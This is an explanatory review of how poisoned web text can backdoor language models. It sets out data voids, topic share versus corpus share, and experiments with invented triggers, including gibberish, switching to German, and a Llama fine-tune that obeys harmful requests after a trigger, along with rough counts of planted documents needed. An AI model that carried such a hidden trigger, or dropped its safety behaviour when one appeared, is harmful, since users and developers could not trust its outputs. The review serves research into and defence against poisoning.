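# Data Voids and Topic-Level Dominance in Language Model Training Data

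## Web training data, poisoning and data voids

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, a unit of text about three quarters of an English word long. It learns to do this from a corpus, a collection of text that now runs to trillions of tokens, most of it from public web pages. Anyone can publish a web page, so some of the training data may come from people who want to change what the model says. Security researchers call such an attempt data poisoning.

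People write far more about some topics than others. The web has a vast amount of text on basketball, very little on a Texas town of 500 people, and none on a word that somebody made up this morning. A single determined author can write most of what exists about the town or the word, even though thousands of pages are a tiny fraction of a corpus with billions of documents. Whether this gives the author influence over a model is an empirical question.

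### How web pages become training text

Much of the raw training data comes from Common Crawl, an organisation that regularly copies a large part of the web and gives the copies away. One copy, made over two weeks, contains 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, according to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026).

Each developer cleans this material in its own way, though *FLUX* (2026), a paper on building such datasets, describes the core design of the existing pipelines as largely the same. One well-documented case can stand for many. The Allen Institute for AI releases the data and code behind its Olmo models, and Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, give document counts for most of the steps:

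1. The team took 104 archives from Common Crawl, reaching up to 31 December 2024.
2. Software extracted the readable text from each page and dropped the HTML code around it. The starting collection held 252.6 billion documents.
3. Filters threw out spam and adult sites, pages that were very short or very long, pages full of symbols or internal repetition, and everything not in English. That left 38.8 billion documents.
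4. Deduplication removed exact copies, then near-copies, then long passages that recurred across documents. That left 9.7 billion.
5. The team sorted these pages by topic, scored them for quality, and drew the pretraining mix from them, leaving out poor pages and repeating the best ones up to seven times. With scientific PDFs, code and some smaller sources added, the mix came to 3.87 billion documents and 5.93 trillion tokens. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, consists of learning to predict this text.
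6. A much smaller "midtraining" stage followed, on 100 billion tokens of selected and synthetic text, and eventually post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. Part of post-training is fine-tuning, which means further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of data.

About 4% of the starting documents remained after step 4. An ordinary English page is more likely than that to remain, because the discarded documents include all the pages in other languages and all the surplus copies. Researchers have separately measured the inclusion probability of planted text, which is the chance that a given piece of it ends up in the final corpus.

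These steps take time. The web text in Olmo 3 ends in December 2024, and the report on the models appeared a year later. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) documents a more recent model and describes much the same steps, with crawl data up to October 2025, about six months before publication.

### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines data poisoning as an attack in which the adversary controls part of the training data. The adversary needs no access to the developer's computers. Text on a public page may be enough if a crawler collects it, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that scraping a wide range of public sources makes models more vulnerable. A planted document is one that the attacker wrote or altered so that it would enter the training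 data.

The attacker may want the model to repeat a falsehood to anyone who asks, for instance that some supplement is safe for children. Another possible goal is a backdoor, a behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a particular word or phrase, called the trigger. One example in the catalogue is a phrase that makes a model drop its safety restrictions. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor. The trigger has to be rare in normal use, because if users typed it every day, the odd behaviour would spoil the model's ordinary performance and make them suspicious.

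That requirement also means that the attacker usually writes nearly all the documents containing the phrase, because a phrase that users almost never type is usually also one that web authors almost never write. If the attacker instead makes a false claim about a real subject, other people may have written about that subject too. Competing text is text on the same topic in which someone other than the attacker says something else.

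Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning attacks potentially practical because they may require only a relatively small portion of the total dataset. Security researchers might naturally measure an attack this way, by comparing the planted text with the whole dataset. People who work on search engines came to compare planted text with whatever else exists on the same subject.

### Data voids

Nieman Lab's *Watch your language* (2019) traces the phenomenon to a contest in 2004. A company called DarkBlue announced a phrase that appeared nowhere on the web, "nigritude ultramarine", and offered prizes to anyone who got a page to the top of Google's results for it. Specialists in search engine optimisation (making pages rank highly) flooded the web with the phrase, but they lost to a blogger, Anil Dash. He wrote a single post and asked his readers to link to it, and it was still the first result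 fifteen years later.

In *Making Sense of Data Voids*, from the research institute Data & Society, the researcher danah boyd recalls watching in 2016, with Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft's search engine Bing, as conspiracy theorists, supplement salesmen and hate groups captured search terms that few people used. Golebiewski called the gaps these groups exploited "data voids". Data & Society dates the term to May 2018 and defines it as search queries that turn up few or no results. According to boyd, Google preferred "information gap" to avoid using a Microsoft employee's term. The meaning has since widened to cover any subject or search term on which little or no reliable text exists.

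*Data Voids*, a short primer by Golebiewski and boyd (2018), illustrated the weakness with Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas town of roughly 500 people. Google and Bing both reported tens of thousands of results for the name, but most of the first page was text that weather, property and directory sites generate automatically for every town in the country. Hardly anyone searched for the town. Golebiewski and boyd thought an outsider could get onto the first page fairly easily with some new pages and a little optimisation.

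The primer listed three types of void. By February 2019 boyd (2019), in *The Fragmentation of Truth*, counted four, and in the full report of October 2019 Golebiewski and boyd settled on five:

- Breaking news. People suddenly search for a name before reporters have published anything reliable about it. After a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017, far-right groups quickly spread the claim that he belonged to the left-wing movement Antifa, and early searchers found it.
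- Strategic new terms. Manipulators coin a phrase, build up material around it and then try to get it into the news. Conspiracy theorists used "crisis actor" to say that survivors of mass shootings were hired performers. Videos under that label had piled up for years by the time a CNN interview in 2018 sent a large audience looking for it.
- Outdated terms. Writers abandon a term sooner than searchers do, and whoever still writes about it gets to redefine it. The example in Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, is "social justice", where the text has shifted from activists and institutions to opponents who mock "social justice warriors".
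- Fragmented concepts. Two wordings for one matter lead to separate bodies of text. In the summer of 2018, searches for "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" returned different clusters of pages with different politics.
- Problematic queries. Hardly anyone except people with an agenda writes for the question as phrased. When boyd searched YouTube for "Did the Holocaust happen?", the first result came from a Holocaust denier.

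Some of these voids last longer than others. *The spike and the long tail* (EC, Copeland and colleagues, 2020) compared search interest in several known voids with the dates of news coverage and Wikipedia edits. Mainstream reporting quickly filled the breaking news voids. Others persisted for years, drawing few searches while bad material slowly accumulated. These slower voids are probably the greater concern for training data. A corpus collected a year after Sutherland Springs contains the articles that debunked the hoax as well as the hoax itself, but a void that no journalist noticed stays much as the manipulators left it.

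### From search results to training data

*Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) extends the concern to language models. Troll farms already produce false web content in bulk, and models may absorb it in training, perhaps more thoroughly than people do, since boredom doesn't limit how much repetitive or obviously fabricated text a model takes in. The analogy with search is useful but inexact in several ways.

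A search engine ranks pages when someone searches, using the words on each page, the links and what earlier searchers clicked on. According to Golebiewski and boyd, fewer than 3% of Bing queries lead to clicks past the first page of results, so a manipulator needs only a few high places. Dash took the top place from many competitors with a single well-linked post. Training does not rank pages in response to a query. The Olmo 3 recipe favours some topics and levels of quality, but it blends the text before anyone asks a question, and none of the steps that Ettinger and colleagues describe after the crawl depends on how many people link to a page. If a corpus had included the contest pages, the losing pages would have gone in alongside Dash's. Quantity may therefore matter more in training than in search, though deduplication limits the effect of copying the same page.

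Errors also take longer to fix in a language model than in a search engine. A search engine can demote a bad page or add a good new one without rebuilding everything else. A language model keeps what it learned from last year's web until its developer retrains it or corrects the error in some other way.

Guerra and colleagues observe that an ordinary search results page gives readers some warning, because they can see the odd mix of blogs and fringe forums and the lack of reputable sources. A chatbot's finished answer hides those signals. They tested chatbots that look up web pages while answering and found planted pages in 31% of the responses, but they explicitly left poisoning of the training data aside. A web-searching model can cite the page it used, but a model that answers from training alone has no retrieved page to cite, and the reader cannot tell whether a sentence is based on ten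 thousand documents or a dozen by the same author.

### Corpus share and topic share

Guerra and colleagues open with an imaginary children's supplement called Ulvexa, a name chosen because nothing about it existed online. It will do to fix the two measures. Let *p* be the number of planted documents that reach the corpus, *c* the number of competing documents on the same topic, and *N* the number of documents in the whole corpus. Then

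- corpus share = *p* / *N*
- topic share = *p* / (*p* + *c*)

Suppose an attacker plants 200 pages praising Ulvexa, and all of them enter a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, which also contains ten sceptical pages by other people. With *N* at 3.87 billion, the corpus share is about 0.000005%, or one document in 19 million, while the topic share is 200/210, or about 95%. If the attacker instead writes 200 pages about basketball, against a million competing documents, the corpus share stays the same but the topic share falls to 0.02%.

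Topic share is the harder of the two to measure, because somebody has to decide where the topic ends. Ten documents compete with the planted ones if the topic is Ulvexa, but many more do if it is children's supplements. It is also unclear whether to count pages that only mention a name. The directory listings for Harrold-Oklaunion contain the town's name, but they would neither support nor contradict a false story about its mayor. The choice between counting documents and counting tokens also matters somewhat, since a long document gives the model more text to learn from than a short one.

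Topic share can get close to 1 when little has been written about a topic. This can happen with niche topics, such as underwater basket weaving, which Golebiewski and boyd contrast with basketball. It can also happen with rare names of people or towns. Nieman Lab quotes the 2019 report as saying that, in August of that year, the top YouTube result for the name of a father whose child was murdered at Sandy Hook was a video calling him a crisis actor. Invented phrases like "nigritude ultramarine" start with no competing text.

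The fourth is the low-resource language, which has little digital text compared with English, so text is scarce on all topics. The 2019 report predicted that data voids would be a greater concern outside English, and *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) suggests that an attacker may find it easier to saturate the available text in such a language. This can affect only models whose developers keep text in that language. Olmo 3's web filter keeps only English, and the one in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* keeps only English and Chinese, so the exposed models are those intended to be more widely multilingual.

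Whether a model learns the planted text could depend on that text's share of the corpus, its share of the topic, or the number of planted documents, *p*. These can change separately. Doubling the corpus with unrelated text halves the corpus share and leaves the other two unchanged. Adding 190 honest pages about Ulvexa cuts the topic share from 95% to 50% and barely changes the other two. If corpus share is what matters, larger corpora protect every topic at once, and an attacker has to write more each time they grow. If topic share matters, each topic has to be protected separately, by someone writing the missing pages. If only *p* matters, neither remedy helps much. Some mixture seems more likely than any one of these alone. A single planted page about an unused word already has a topic share of 1, and it would be surprising if one page among 3.87 billion taught a model very much.

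## How much text open corpora hold on rare topics

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) gave an early and clear statement of the idea that an attacker competes only with training material on the same topic. It studied image generators, which learn from pictures paired with captions. A model learns what a dog looks like mainly from pictures whose captions mention dogs or something similar, and there are far fewer of those than there are pictures in the whole dataset. The paper called this property concept sparsity and argued that it made the size of the whole dataset the wrong comparison for an attacker. The common view in 2023 was that nobody could realistically poison these models, because attacks on older image classifiers had needed poison amounting to about a fifth of the training data, and a fifth of several hundred million pictures is out of reach for an ordinary attacker.

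### Concept sparsity in image datasets

Shan and colleagues counted the nouns in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a popular training set of 600 million pictures. "Dog" appeared in 0.1% of captions and "fantasy" in 0.04%. More than 92% of nouns each appeared in less than 0.04%, or fewer than 240,000 captions. Counting related words as well, such as "puppy" and "wolf" for "dog", raised the figure for "portrait" from 0.17% to 3.28%, but the figure for "alien" only from 0.0087% to 0.012%.

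They then attacked 121 concepts, at first by putting the wrong captions on pictures, such as labeling cats as dogs. One model was trained from scratch on a million image-caption pairs, which included an average of 2,260 clean pictures related to each concept. As judged by people, the model drew the wrong thing 82% of the time with 500 planted pictures and 98% of the time with 1,000. A refined attack, which altered the pictures in ways the eye doesn't notice, needed only about 100 pictures.

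The number of planted pictures needed for a 90% success rate rose linearly with the number of clean pictures of the concept, averaging 2% of that number, as expected if topic share decides the outcome. So 100 planted pictures would not always be enough. If the same ratio held for a model trained from scratch on all of LAION-Aesthetic, an attack on "dog" would take about 12,000 pictures, which is still only 0.002% of the dataset.

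Shan and colleagues also attacked three large existing models, including Stable Diffusion XL. These had already been trained on an average of 986,000 clean pictures per concept, and attacks using 1,000 crudely mislabelled pictures still succeeded more than 90% of the time. But the planted pictures were part of a later update of 100,000 pictures, so they made up about 1% of the training data in that round. The result is better evidence about late updates than about training on planted and clean material together.

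These numbers should not be applied directly to language models. A caption usually names a few things that the picture shows, so an attacker has only one link to change, between a word and an appearance. A web page may mention dozens of people and places in passing, and a language model learns many separate facts about each. A thousand pages with the wrong founding date for a town would not obviously affect what the model learns about the town's location. The refined attack was also so efficient because it made slight changes to pixels, which text does not have. The same counting can be done for text, although it is harder.

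### Counting documents on a topic

The simplest method is to search the corpus for a name. In *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, He, He and colleagues (2025) looked up 100 names in Dolma, the 11-terabyte corpus behind earlier Olmo models. Scanning the full text took 20 hours on 64 processors, while using a prebuilt index took 20 minutes.

*Infini-gram* (2024) introduced a widely used search engine of this kind. It relies on a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All the occurrences of "Harrold-Oklaunion" are therefore next to each other. The program finds the first and the last by repeatedly halving the range it searches, and the distance between them gives the count. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) used this software to index all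 7.4 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's training data, including the later stages. Indexing took seven days on 16 machines with 380 processor cores each, and the project used about 100 terabytes of storage. Few individuals have these resources, though a university can provide them.

Other tools serve slightly different purposes. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) describes a platform that searches for phrases and counts documents, web domains and duplicates. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that traces a model's answer back to training documents containing the same stretches of wording. According to *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024), the first two can serve as starting points for indexing any dataset, so a commercial developer could run the same checks on a private corpus.

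All of these match strings of characters, and names are ambiguous. "Buffalo" may be a city, a football team or an animal. Entity linking software instead uses context to decide which person, place or thing each mention refers to. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) applied entity linking to all of English Wikipedia and also traced phrases like "the team" back to what they refer to. Its index found more correct passages than string search did for 66% to 80% of the entities tested, depending on the string method. At least 97% of the passages it returned were about the entity. As the list of results grew longer, that share fell to 84% for searches on the exact official name and to 27% for searches that ignored capital letters and included nicknames.

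Adding nicknames and other aliases made string search worse on balance, because the extra false matches outweighed the extra correct ones. He et al. summed the counts for all known names of each entity, so their counts for ambiguous names are probably too high. But careful entity linking takes a lot of computation. Gottesman et al. needed five days on eight high-end GPUs to process 3.6 billion tokens. The Olmo 3 data is about 2,000 times larger and would take 28 years on the same hardware.

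### How unevenly text is distributed

Well-known topics can have millions of mentions in an open corpus. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 441 million mentions of China in the Olmo 2 pretraining corpus, 211.5 million of France, 67.3 million of Brazil and 6.8 million of Luxembourg.

Even Luxembourg has far more coverage than most things with an entry in a reference database. He and colleagues counted mentions in Dolma of the English-named entities in Wikidata5M, a large collection of people, places, organisations and other entities. About two-thirds appeared fewer than 1,000 times, and only about 5% appeared more than 100,000 times. The number of documents that mention an entity is lower than its number of mentions, since a page about a town, for example, tends to repeat the town's name. Wikidata5M also leaves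 out everything too new or too minor to have an entry, which would include a supplement like Ulvexa and nearly all private individuals.

Suppose an attacker got 1,000 pages into Dolma, each naming the target once. For two-thirds of the entities on He and colleagues' list, those pages would supply more than half of all mentions. For a subject mentioned as often as China, they would supply about 0.0002%.

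Raw counts are comparable only within one corpus and one method. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) queried a public infini-gram index and reports an average of 43,500 occurrences for a set of companies and their headquarters cities, and 128,500 for countries and their capitals. The country average is about a fiftieth of what Chan and colleagues found for Luxembourg alone, so the two studies' counts must differ greatly in the text they cover or in how they were made. The company average is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often other corpora mention subjects that are well known but not famous.

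Wikipedia page views are easier to obtain than counts of mentions in the training data, but they are a poor guide to rarely mentioned topics, which are the ones an assessor without a large computer would want to use them for. Mozafari and colleagues compared the two measures on 2,000 entities, made up of the most and the least mentioned from a random sample. The average rank correlation was 0.755 overall (1 would mean the same order in both lists). Among the least mentioned entities it was 0.10, and for people it was practically zero. Some of that drop is to be expected, since ranking is harder within a narrow range, but the correlation was still 0.41 among the most mentioned entities, which are also a restricted group.

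### Frequency and recall

Scarce text matters to an attacker only if the amount of text affects what a model learns. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) tested this with trivia questions in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter open model from the same year, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

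People who could see the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the rare questions, which counts against the idea that those questions are just harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell significantly on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but barely changed on those with few, because the first model had mostly got them wrong anyway. This is mildly reassuring about rare topics, because it means a handful of ordinary documents taught these models little.

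Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tracked how well a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model recalled 1,197 facts in 12 languages during pretraining. For each fact, they counted the documents in Dolma that mention both the subject and the answer. The logarithm of that count had a correlation of 0.93 with the probability that the model recalled the fact. In English, the cut-off that best separated recalled facts from missed ones was 108 documents, and it classified 82% of facts correctly. In other languages the accuracy ranged from 60% to 84%, so frequency predicts average recall across a group of facts much better than it predicts recall of any single fact.

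The 200 planted Ulvexa pages would exceed the English cut-off, but this doesn't establish that a model would believe them. Most of the facts in the test were well documented in English, so there were few examples near the cut-off. Some facts, such as which continent a country is in, also had only a handful of possible answers.

Many facts in other languages were exceptions to the rule, including 384 in Catalan that the model recalled even though they fell below the cut-off. Liu, Wang and colleagues attribute most such cases to transfer from English, which worked best for names and for languages written in the Latin alphabet. If true facts transfer this way, plentiful English text may also compete with a false claim planted in Catalan. A topic share calculated from Catalan pages alone would then overstate how much the attacker dominates the topic.

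Gottesman and colleagues put a false statement in the prompt, such as "The capital of France is Rome," and asked the model to complete the same sentence. It gave the false answer most often when the subject and the true answer had rarely appeared together in training. If false text planted in the training data works similarly, it will more easily override facts that the data rarely covers. But the comparison is loose because a statement in the prompt, unlike training text, is part of the model's input when it answers.

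In all of these studies, it is hard to tell apart the three measures set out earlier: the number of documents, their share of the corpus and their share of the topic. Within a single corpus the total is fixed, so the first two rise and fall together. The third hardly varies, because nearly everyone who writes about a fact such as Dante's birthplace agrees on it. The same limitation applies to the experiments by Chan and colleagues, who mixed worked examples of comparing countries by size into a corpus of 1.1 billion tokens. Their small model failed to learn the comparison when the examples made up 0.01% of the corpus and learned it at 0.1%. Because the total was held constant, ten times the share was also ten times the number of examples, so the apparent threshold could be in either one. Separating the two would require changing the size of the corpus while keeping the planted text the same.

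### What the counts miss

Exact search misses paraphrases. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with the variables renamed. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace did far worse than a rival method at ranking the true source first, because each changed name broke up the matching text. Rewording prose should have much the same effect. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) offers a partial remedy, a search that tolerates substituted, added and missing words and still covers trillion-token corpora in under 0.3 seconds. It found copies of test questions in training data that earlier tools had missed. Missed paraphrases are a serious problem for counting how often a claim appears, because people can phrase it in hundreds of ways. They matter little for an invented name like Ulvexa, since every page about it has to use the name.

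A count of zero is also hard to interpret. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) leaves out entities with a count of zero because the linking software may have failed to recognise them. Kandpal and colleagues discarded questions with a count of zero for a similar reason. This is sensible, but it means that studies relating frequency to recall do not cover subjects with no text at all, which are the most complete kind of data void.

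A count also doesn't show who wrote the documents. A thousand pages about a company could all be rewrites of one press release, which deduplication may not catch. Pages that merely mention a name, like the directory listings for Harrold-Oklaunion, also inflate the count, so an obscure topic may have much less genuine competing text than its count suggests. A sudden rise in a count isn't a reliable sign of an attack either. When Shan and colleagues compared pairs of random samples, each with 500,000 captioned pictures from the same dataset, over 19% of concepts differed in frequency by more than 30% between the two.

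The developers of the most widely used models mostly do not disclose their training data. For well-known subjects, open corpora are probably a fair guide to what that data contains. Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents relevant to the same trivia questions in five open corpora, and the rank correlations between the counts ran from 0.87 to 0.97. A study by He and colleagues found that Llama and Qwen models, whose data is private, showed the same pattern as Olmo in having more trouble with certain facts about rare entities. But most of the trivia questions had between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents. Corpora could differ more on a topic with a dozen pages, since one developer's filter might keep them all and another's might keep none.

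Perhaps the most serious gap concerns narrow questions within widely covered topics. Kandpal and colleagues found that when a question's subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents about the subject alone was no longer related to whether the model answered correctly. Even counting documents that contain both overstates how much relevant text exists. In a sample of documents that their method had marked as relevant, only 33% contained enough to answer the question, and 40% contained nothing useful. Basketball is widely covered, but there may be no text at all about who treated one college team's injuries in 1974, and anyone who writes a page about it would be the only source.

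## Pretraining experiments with an invented trigger phrase

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted the same number of documents in corpora of very different sizes. This let them separate the effect of the number of documents from the effect of their share of the corpus, which the recall studies could not do. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute ran the study together. In earlier experiments, including those by Zhang and colleagues, the planted documents made up a fixed percentage of the corpus. For a large model, even 0.1% is more text than an attacker could plausibly supply.

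### Gibberish after a trigger

The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for making the best use of a given amount of computing power, which came to 12 billion tokens for the smallest and 260 billion for the largest. To vary the amount of text without changing the model size, they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual number of tokens. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random positions. The team ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

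The trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets, and the model was supposed to write gibberish after it. Each planted document contained the opening of an ordinary document, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it in a model that had only been pretrained, whereas obeying harmful requests would be noticeable only in a model that had already learned to refuse them.

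They measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when the tokens of a text are hard to predict. If a model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the *i*-th of a text's *n* tokens, then

- perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

Each model continued 300 excerpts of ordinary text, once with the trigger appended and once without. The score was the difference in perplexity between the two sets of continuations. A perplexity of 20 means the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a random pick from 20 equally likely ones. The researchers counted a rise of more than 50 as a success, since text at that level was visibly damaged.

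The attack succeeded at all four model sizes with 250 planted documents, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. It failed at all four with 100 documents. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's training data and 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's, so the attack still worked when the planted share was 22 times smaller. The largest model trained on roughly a billion tokens of clean text between one planted document and the next.

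Charts published by Anthropic show some differences between the models, however. With 250 documents, the smallest model ended with a rise of about 240, against 400 or more for the others. With 500, all four ended with rises between about 355 and 460. The team tried only three document counts, so 250 isn't a measured threshold. In the 7- and 13-billion-parameter runs, the gibberish began once the model had seen about 100 to 125 planted documents, while the 600-million-parameter model needed about 150 to 250. The true minimum for this behaviour is probably between 100 and 250, and perhaps a little lower for larger models.

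Model size and corpus size grew together across the 22-fold range. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which could have cancelled out some of the dilution by extra clean text. The runs with half and double the usual data avoid this problem. The 600-million-parameter model started producing gibberish after about the same number of planted documents whether its corpus held 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. This is direct evidence that dilution has little effect, but only over a fourfold range.

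### Switching to German

Gibberish is a crude behaviour, so Souly and colleagues also tried to make a model switch from English to German after a trigger. Training from scratch was too expensive to repeat many times, so they resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers had released copies from many points in its training. They started from the halfway point and varied the share of planted samples in the new data from 0.1% to 5%. The success rate depended on how many planted samples the model had seen so far, and hardly at all on how much clean text had come between them.

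The one exception was that the model needed to see more planted samples before the attack worked when they made up half of a training batch instead of a tenth. Each batch held 1,024 samples, and the model's parameters changed once per batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that success depends on the number of successive updates that include planted text, so packing many samples into one update wastes some of them. In the most extreme test, with batches made up entirely of planted samples, a high success rate took four batches, or about 4,100 samples, whether Pythia had completed a quarter, half or nearly all of its original training.

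A real attacker's documents would be scattered across a huge corpus and seldom share a batch, so the packing effect probably matters little in practice. But the effect suggests that the number of documents may be a proxy for the number of updates.

The effect also faded when the researchers trained Pythia further on clean text alone. Over at least 1,700 more steps, the success rate slowly fell from nearly 100%. The speed of the decline depended on how the planted samples had been arranged, but the researchers compared only three arrangements, so they drew no conclusion about why. The 72 main runs do not test this kind of decay because their training data included planted documents until the end.

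### More clean data in fine-tuning

The same pattern appeared when the planted examples were in the fine-tuning data. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the success rate. They also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German. The success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 planted examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

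Souly and colleagues fitted formulas to these results. In the fine-tuning formulas, the number of planted examples needed for a given success rate grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size, so a hundredfold larger dataset needs only three to five more planted examples. The researchers warn that other formulas could also fit the data, so readers should not take the exact form seriously.

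The learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the model, made a much bigger difference. Lowering it by a factor of 16 in the GPT-3.5 runs raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The number needed is therefore near-constant only as the clean data grows, with the behaviour and the training settings held fixed. The results don't show that 250, or any other number, applies generally.

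Later fine-tuning work supports the emphasis on absolute numbers. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tested a more complex behaviour in 161 runs and found that whether the backdoor took hold depended on the number of planted examples, not their share of the data, but that it never took hold with fewer than 750 of them.

Adding clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers, each requested by a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but they came from a copy of the model instructed to answer in German, and training on such lists can pass on a behavior. After training on these lists alone, the model never answered Michael in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists requested by other users, the model answered Michael in German 72% of the time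 and still answered everyone else in English.

Their explanation is that the task and the name always occur together in the planted examples, so a model trained only on those could associate German with either one. The clean examples contain the task without the name or German, which leaves only the name as a predictor of German. A pretraining corpus always contains plenty of text without the trigger, so it would normally provide this contrast from the start. Clarke and colleagues also found that a minimum number of planted examples is necessary. In a similar experiment on a different behaviour, cutting the planted examples from 600 to 100 while keeping the total number of examples the same reduced the effect from 77% of responses to 8%.

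### The trigger as an extreme data void

A billion tokens of clean text do little to dilute one planted document, perhaps because none of that text is about the trigger. Souly and colleagues did not test this interpretation, but several readers on the technology forum Hacker News arrived at it independently. SoftTalker wrote that the result makes sense if the trigger is very rare in the training data, since the size of the corpus then hardly matters. In a thread begun by LudwigNagasena, another reader remarked that the attacker supplies the only examples of what follows the trigger phrase.

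An invented trigger is about as complete a data void as anyone could construct. In the terms used for Ulvexa, the trigger is the topic and there are no competing documents, so the topic share is 100% whether the corpus has 6 billion tokens or 260 billion.

If this reading is correct, the experiments rule out corpus share as the deciding factor for this kind of attack, but they don't show how topic share matters, because it never changed. sfink, also on the forum, called the result "non-contended poisoning" and asked what happens when the training data contains competing text. Another reader answered with a toy model that predicts each word from only the previous one. If one training example has gibberish after the trigger and another has clear text, the toy model produces each half the time. Real language models use much more context, so the toy model shows why competition might matter but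 can't predict how much.

Topic share cannot be the whole explanation, because it was also 1 in the runs with 100 documents, which failed. Some minimum amount of exposure seems necessary even when nobody else has written about the topic.

The interpretation also assumes that the trigger was absent from the clean data, but Souly and colleagues don't report a count of it. The word "sudo" is a common Linux command, so it must appear often in any corpus that includes programming text. The version in capitals and angle brackets is surely much rarer, though it could appear as a placeholder in instructions. The assumption is safer for the German experiments, because Souly and colleagues took their trigger, three invented Latin-sounding words, from a 2023 paper, and the corpus behind Pythia dates from 2020. For a public corpus, a search engine like infini-gram could quickly check whether the trigger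 appears.

The closest test of whether a trigger needs to be unused comes from models trained on DNA instead of text. In *Poisoning the Genome*, Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) tried three triggers in two models, including a short sequence absent from every genome in the training data and the TATA box, a common genetic signal. The TATA box never worked in a model that reads DNA in chunks of six letters, and the researchers attribute this to the trigger's last chunk being among the most frequent in the corpus. This result fits the idea that natural data competes with planted data.

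The unused sequence worked in both models, but it needed the most exposure of any trigger that worked. It passed 80% activation when planted samples made up about 0.7% to 0.8% of the training data so far. The third trigger, a natural binding site for a protein, needed about 0.55% to 0.6%. Absence of competition therefore can't be all that matters, or the unused sequence should have needed the least exposure. Perhaps a model learns more readily from a pattern it has already met a few times. The TATA box worked in the other model, which reads one letter at a time, so how a model divides up its input also matters.

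*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured how much corrupted training text worsens a model's predictions of ordinary text, where no trigger phrase limits the damage. The relative rise in perplexity was roughly *C*ε^*a*, where ε is the corrupted share of the corpus, and *C* and *a* vary with the size of the model and the length of training. In contrast to the trigger experiments, the share does predict the damage here. The data void reading would lead one to expect this, since the "topic" is ordinary language and the whole clean corpus competes with the corrupted text. The result is only weak support for that reading, though, because the models compared were trained on the same number of tokens, so a larger share also meant more corrupted text.

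### How narrow the effect is

Souly and colleagues tested whether their models also responded to near-triggers, phrases similar to the trigger. A backdoor that responded to every odd-looking phrase would be easy to notice, and it would mean that planted text about one topic affects others. A Llama model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 100 of them planted, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. It behaved normally on 93% of those with a near-trigger and on all of those with neither. Pythia produced some German in response to near-triggers at first, but this mostly disappeared during further training on clean data, well before the response to the real trigger did.

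So the effect was fairly narrow, with some spillover. The team did not report near-trigger tests for the 72 gibberish models, so we know only that those models wrote normally when there was no trigger at all.

In other settings, a backdoor may respond to more than its exact trigger. When Koilakos and colleagues changed one letter in each of two DNA triggers, the backdoors still activated between 26% and 86% of the time, depending on the model and the trigger. Planted text about an invented name might therefore also affect answers about similar names.

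### Objections and the tests of 2026

UK AISI's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* says the finding suggests that poisoning could be more feasible than people had believed. The main objections are about how far the result generalizes, and the researchers concede many of them.

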